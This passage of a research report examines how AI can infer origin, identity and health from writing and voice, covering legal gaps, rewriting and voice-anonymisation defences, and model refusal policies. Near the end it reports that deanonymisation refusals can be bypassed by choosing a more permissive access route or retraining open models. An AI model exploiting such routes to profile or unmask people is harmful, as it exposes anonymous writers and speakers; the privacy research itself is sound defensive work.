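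Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy. Applicants can dispute the result in their interview, but they receive little information about the software and cannot find out how it classified their speech or how far it influenced the decision. Beck found no pending court case about DIAS and thinks these obstacles threaten applicants' chances of bringing one. Ordinary procedure probably also contributes to the lack of cases, because German law generally lets people challenge a procedural step only together with the final decision. Applicants who win protection have nothing to appeal against, and those who lose usually gain more by proving where they come from than by proving that the software was unlawful.

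A legal challenge to DIAS is still possible. In February 2023, Germany's highest administrative court ruled that BAMF acted unlawfully by searching an Afghan woman's phone at the start of her asylum procedure without first considering less intrusive ways to establish her identity. A similar argument against DIAS would be weaker, because a recording of someone describing a picture reveals much less than a phone does.

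### Inferences that no rule here clearly covers

In Europe, the GDPR's general duties of fairness and accuracy apply to most guesses about identifiable people. None of the more specific rules described above clearly forbids or controls the following:

- **A private person naming the author of an anonymous post.** The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, and BIPA excludes writing samples. Britain makes it a crime to re-identify data that an organisation has de-identified, but someone who simply writes under a pseudonym is in a different position.
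- **A bank or employer guessing a speaker's home region from an accent.** The region is not a special category of data unless it also reveals ethnic origin, and the AI Act does not ban the guess.
- **A language model judging a writer by dialect when nobody asked it to.** The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested never had to name a race, so there may be no recorded inference for anyone to request or correct. Discrimination law could apply to the resulting decision, if the person ever learned what had influenced it.
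- **An American prison or police force inferring illness from recorded calls.** BIPA and Washington's health data law both leave out state agencies.
- **An advertiser acting on interests that suggest an illness, without labelling anyone as ill.** European case law points towards protection, but American state laws may depend on whether the company "identified" a health condition.
- **A company training a model that can detect illness, before anyone uses it.** Data protection law covers the people whose recordings went into the model, but not the people whose voices someone may later test with it.

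## Whether technical measures can protect people

Where the law has gaps, people can try to protect themselves by changing what they write or how they sound. They can also hope that AI companies train their models to refuse to guess a person's origin, identity or health.

### Removing clues by hand

To hide personal information in their writing, people first have to notice what reveals it. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 240 adults in the United States. Each participant read four short comments from SynthPAI, a collection of made-up online posts by fictional people. Every comment revealed one of eight attributes, such as occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely an AI was to infer each attribute, learned the answer, and then rewrote the comment to hide the attribute.

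When a comment revealed an attribute, participants rated that attribute as likely or very likely 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers on the five-point scale. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). These scores slightly understate their skill, because they were better at ruling out attributes that a comment did not reveal. But they also knew they were looking for clues, and people posting online seldom look for them.

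The researchers tested the rewrites by having a language model try the inference again. Participants' rewrites prevented it 28% of the time, and ChatGPT's 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from messages to chatbots, prevented it 24% of the time when it replaced details with placeholders and 12% when it replaced them with more general words. Those figures cover only the 78% of comments in which Rescriber found something to remove. If the attribute could still be inferred from all the others, its overall rates were about 19% and 9%. The study used only 32 different comments, so the figures for the tools are rough. Participants and ChatGPT were also told which attribute to hide, an advantage that real writers don't have.

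Most participants paraphrased, which was the least effective method. The model inferred that one writer was a taxi driver from a comment that mentioned driving people around. It still did so after a participant changed this to giving people rides, but not after ChatGPT removed the mention of driving. Participants sometimes did better than ChatGPT. When a comment described a ghost in Munich's Residenz, the model still guessed Munich after ChatGPT changed the building to "a famous palace", but not after a participant changed it to "local ghost story spot".

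In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, deleting details 63% and making them more general 67%. The researchers had aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures in the sample, so all three rates are probably too high for rewrites in general. The ranking is still useful to anyone who wants to hide a fact, because deleting it or making it more general works better than rephrasing it.

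### Letting a model rewrite the text

Staab and colleagues automated this work with two language models. One simulates a snooper by listing what it can infer from a text and why. The other edits the revealing passages, and these steps repeat until the first model can infer little more.

*GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) compared several rewriting methods on 723 SynthPAI comments. A separate model, GLM-5, tried to infer the writers' attributes and scored how much of the original meaning remained.

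| Method | Attributes inferred correctly | Meaning preserved (1 = all) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 62% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's standard redaction tool | 61% | 0.94 |
| Repeated rewriting by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 20% | 0.42 |

Staab and colleagues found that masking names and places is not enough. GRASP hides much more and is small enough to run on the user's own computer, so the private text doesn't have to go to an AI company first. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting by small local models can make a text useless, and GRASP's most private setting comes close to doing so.

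This loss of meaning follows partly from how Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained the program. It produced eight rewrites of each text, and training favoured those with the highest scores on this formula:

**score = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × usefulness**

**privacy = 0.7 × (share of attributes with no confident guess) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence of the guesses)**

The measure of usefulness combined readability, preserved meaning and the absence of invented facts. A rewrite scored −1 if it fell below a minimum usefulness, or if it was less than half or more than twice the length of the original. Above that minimum, hiding another attribute could raise the score far more than keeping the text faithful could.

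The researchers also tried penalising the program only when the snooping model guessed correctly. The program then learned to reword clues just enough to mislead that model, but GLM-5 could still guess correctly from many of them. Someone who plants misleading details in a post runs the same risk, because a better model released later may still infer the truth.

Some attributes are much harder to hide than others. At its most private setting, GRASP cut correct guesses about location from 47% to 5%, but about income only from 56% to 54%. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that rewriting protects poorly when there are few possible answers, as with gender or income level. Their rewriting method reduced correct guesses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 68% to 35% on SynthPAI. These results all come from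 invented comments and from models weaker than the best of late 2026, and neither study tested whether rewriting hides an illness.

Yan and colleagues also tried adding a string of characters to the unchanged text that makes a model refuse to answer. On four small open models, this cut correct guesses from around 50% to below 7%. But finding the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, and someone trying to profile the writer can delete the string if they notice it.

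Rewriting also gives some protection against identification. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 could name the author of 17% of Reddit comments before rewriting and 10% afterwards. Rewriting helped well-known writers much less. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to the model, it named the author of 32 before rewriting and 27 or 28 afterwards.

Most tools rewrite each post separately, but a snooper can study them all together, which is a further problem for people who post frequently. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) cites an experiment on unaltered Reddit comments in which a program placed the true author among its top eight guesses 2% of the time when given one comment and 93% when given 16. Anyone relying on rewriting would therefore need to use it for every post on an account. They would also lose their own way of writing,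 which may be much of the reason they enjoy posting.

### Disguising a voice

Voice anonymisers are meant to disguise the speaker while keeping the words. One type transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read it out. Another extracts the sequence of speech sounds and the rise and fall in pitch, discards the speaker's voiceprint, and rebuilds the recording with somebody else's. The second type can preserve more of the speaker's expression, but it may also preserve their accent, which consists largely of which sounds a person uses and when. It could preserve signs of illness too. If the software keeps the timing of the original, the slow speech and long pauses common in depression will remain.

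Developers compare such systems in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a recurring competition. *Listen to the Features* (2026) describes the 2026 rules, under which a good system must prevent an attacker from recognising the speaker but keep the words and emotion recognisable. The rules include no comparable requirement to hide accent or age.

Even for identity, early results overstated the protection. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) reports that four leading entries had equal error rates of at least 40% against the standard attacker, close to the 50% expected from guessing. All four dropped to the category with a minimum error rate of 20% when other teams built better attackers.

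In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker recognition program on the output of one anonymiser and gave it 200 disguised recordings of each target. Its equal error rate was 21%, but at a threshold that wrongly accepted only one non-matching pair in 10,000, it found more than half of the true matches. Someone searching 10,000 disguised voices would therefore have a better than even chance of finding the right person, with about one false match. With a single recording of each target, the program found only about 1% of the true matches at that threshold, so anonymisation protects an occasional caller much better than a podcaster.

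#### Accent, age and sex

Tsaprazlis and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the disguised speech, and report that these recognised gender and three broad groups of accents almost perfectly. But Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026) found in *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* that the same anonymiser cut an accent classifier's accuracy from 57% to 8%, which is what random guessing among 13 accents would give. A second anonymiser left accuracy at 28%.

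The two studies probably disagree because they tested different attackers. Bakari and colleagues trained their classifier only on ordinary speech, while VoxGuard trained its classifiers on disguised speech. A determined attacker can get such training data by running public recordings through the anonymiser. However, the VoxGuard result may be inflated, because the replacement voices were chosen by gender and accent and the classifiers may partly have recognised those voices. VoxGuard also gives no exact accuracy figures.

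In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) tested four anonymisers on recordings of 72 celebrities. They used each celebrity's nationality as the label for accent. The table shows how often classifiers correctly inferred each attribute from one recording.

| Attribute | Random guessing, weighted by how common each answer is | Original voice | Resonances shifted | Read out from a transcript | Rebuilt from compressed audio codes | Rebuilt from speech sounds |
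|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 55% | 99% | 80% | 47% | 67% | 53% |
| Age (3 groups) | 71% | 76% | 56% | 31% | 65% | 36% |
| Accent (29 groups) | 39% | 64% | 52% | 38% | 38% | 49% |
| Profession (6 groups) | 42% | 53% | 57% | 26% | 38% | 39% |

Shifting the resonances, the simplest method, leaves gender and accent fairly easy to detect. The anonymiser tested in the other two studies (last column) reduced gender detection to chance but left accent detection above chance. Because these classifiers were also trained only on ordinary speech, a better prepared attacker might find out more than the table shows.

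Rahman and colleagues then asked how far the four attributes together could single a person out. Of the 72 speakers, 28 (38.9%) had a combination that nobody else in the group shared. When the attributes were inferred from several undisguised recordings of each speaker, mistakes included, 23 speakers (31.9%) had a unique combination. A snooper could not necessarily identify those 23, because a unique profile can be wrong and match nobody, or match the wrong person.

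The risk also depends on how many people could be the speaker. The four attributes allow 2 × 3 × 29 × 6 = 1,044 combinations, so in a city of a million people, about 960 would share each combination on average. In an office of 72, the same attributes could easily identify whoever left an anonymous voice message.

The paper's test of such an attack is hard to trust. When recordings were disguised by the anonymiser that reads out a transcript, the profiles inferred from them reportedly led to the right speaker 38% of the time if the snooper knew everybody's true attributes. But a correct match required all four inferred attributes to be right, and only 26% of the inferred professions were, so the success rate should have been at most 26%. The researchers may have left out profiles that matched nobody, which would make the attack look more successful than it was.

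### Keeping recordings on the phone

Companies can also improve speech recognition without collecting recordings. In *federated learning*, each phone adjusts a copy of the model to its owner's speech and sends back only the changes. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025), Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues showed that these changes can reveal the speaker's attributes. They adjusted models on public recordings of people with known attributes, averaged the results for each group, and checked which average a new speaker's model most resembled.

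Across three speech models, this method distinguished native from non-native English speakers 80% to 100% of the time, and people aged 18 to 24 from those aged 35 to 44 at least 94% of the time. It detected slurred speech 59% to 81% of the time but was poor at identifying gender. The tests were small and mostly used matched recordings in which everyone read the same sentence, so accuracy on everyday speech might be lower.

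The researchers suggest that a model changes more distinctively when it is trained on a kind of speech that was rare in its earlier training data. When they trained one model on ten accents beforehand, the attack's accuracy on those accents fell from at least 90% to no more than 20%. The attack still worked well on the five accents they tested that were not in that earlier training. Training on more varied speech would therefore improve privacy as well as recognition, but only the company can do it.

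### When models refuse

AI companies can train their models not to make certain inferences. OpenAI described an early policy of this kind in the August 2024 system card (a published safety report) for its voice model GPT-4o. It trained the model to refuse to identify people by their voices unless the recording's content identified them. OpenAI also distinguished traits that a voice cannot establish, such as intelligence or religion, from traits that it plausibly can, such as accent. GPT-4o was meant to refuse questions about the first group and answer questions about the second cautiously, for example by saying that someone sounds British.

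In OpenAI's own tests, the released model refused 98% of the requests to identify a voice that it was supposed to refuse. It responded as intended to 84% of questions about a speaker's attributes, up from 60% for an early version. But the policy allowed the model to describe accents, so it never protected people from guesses about where they come from.

The main developers also restrict how customers may use their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid classifying people by personal traits or biometric data to infer sensitive attributes. Anthropic's 2025 policy bans biometric systems that infer race, religion or political opinions, much as the EU's AI Act does. Google's 2024 policy forbids using biometrics without legally required consent. These rules may deter a company that could lose its account, but they are hard to enforce against someone who pastes in a single paragraph.

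In practice, models refuse inconsistently. In the HearSay test, closed models refused questions about income far more often than those about health. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) reports that models typically rejected only blunt requests, such as to "deanonymize" an author. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the programming interface, so a snooper can choose the more permissive route.

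Open-weight models weaken refusals further, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing. In Desai and colleagues' study, however, the only open-weight model tested on naming anonymous conference reviewers, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named 5% of them, while Fable 5.2 named 55%. The makers of the strongest closed models could therefore prevent many identifications now by training them to refuse reliably. That protection would probably be temporary, since open models keep improving, and a stronger one than DeepSeek's might already do better. Chatbot refusals offer less protection against identification by voice, because speaker recognition programs and accent classifiers are already free to download.

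Stricter refusals would also block good uses of the models. A speech therapist may want a model to describe how a patient's articulation has changed since a stroke. A deaf person following a meeting may want captions that show who is speaking and whether they sound angry. These tasks require the same abilities as screening job applicants for illness or identifying an anonymous caller.

Developers could reduce the conflict by allowing some inferences only in particular products. A captioning program could name colleagues who had agreed to be recognised and label the others by number, such as "Speaker 3". A clinic could use a specialised program under a contract that covers consent and storage, while a general chatbot refused to look for illness in a stranger's voice. This would leave some people without help, such as someone worried about a parent's slurred speech on the phone, but a chatbot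 can tell them to call an ambulance without making a diagnosis.

### What people can do on their own

People who write under a pseudonym have the most control. They can leave out or blur facts about their job, home and family, rewrite the rest with a program on their own computer, and keep separate accounts for separate subjects. These steps work best for people who have published little, because deleting old posts doesn't remove what models have already learned from them.

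Someone who wants to publish a spoken message anonymously can write it down, remove the revealing details and have a synthetic voice read it. This removes the accent and most other traces of the voice, but also the speaker's own expression. This method is much safer than shifting the pitch or resonances of a recording.

Neither approach helps when the listener decides how a person must speak. An asylum seeker describing a picture for DIAS cannot send a synthetic voice, and neither can a prisoner on a monitored call. A job applicant who disguised their voice in a recorded interview would probably not get the job. These people depend on the organisation to limit what it infers and how long it keeps the recording, or on a law that makes it do so.
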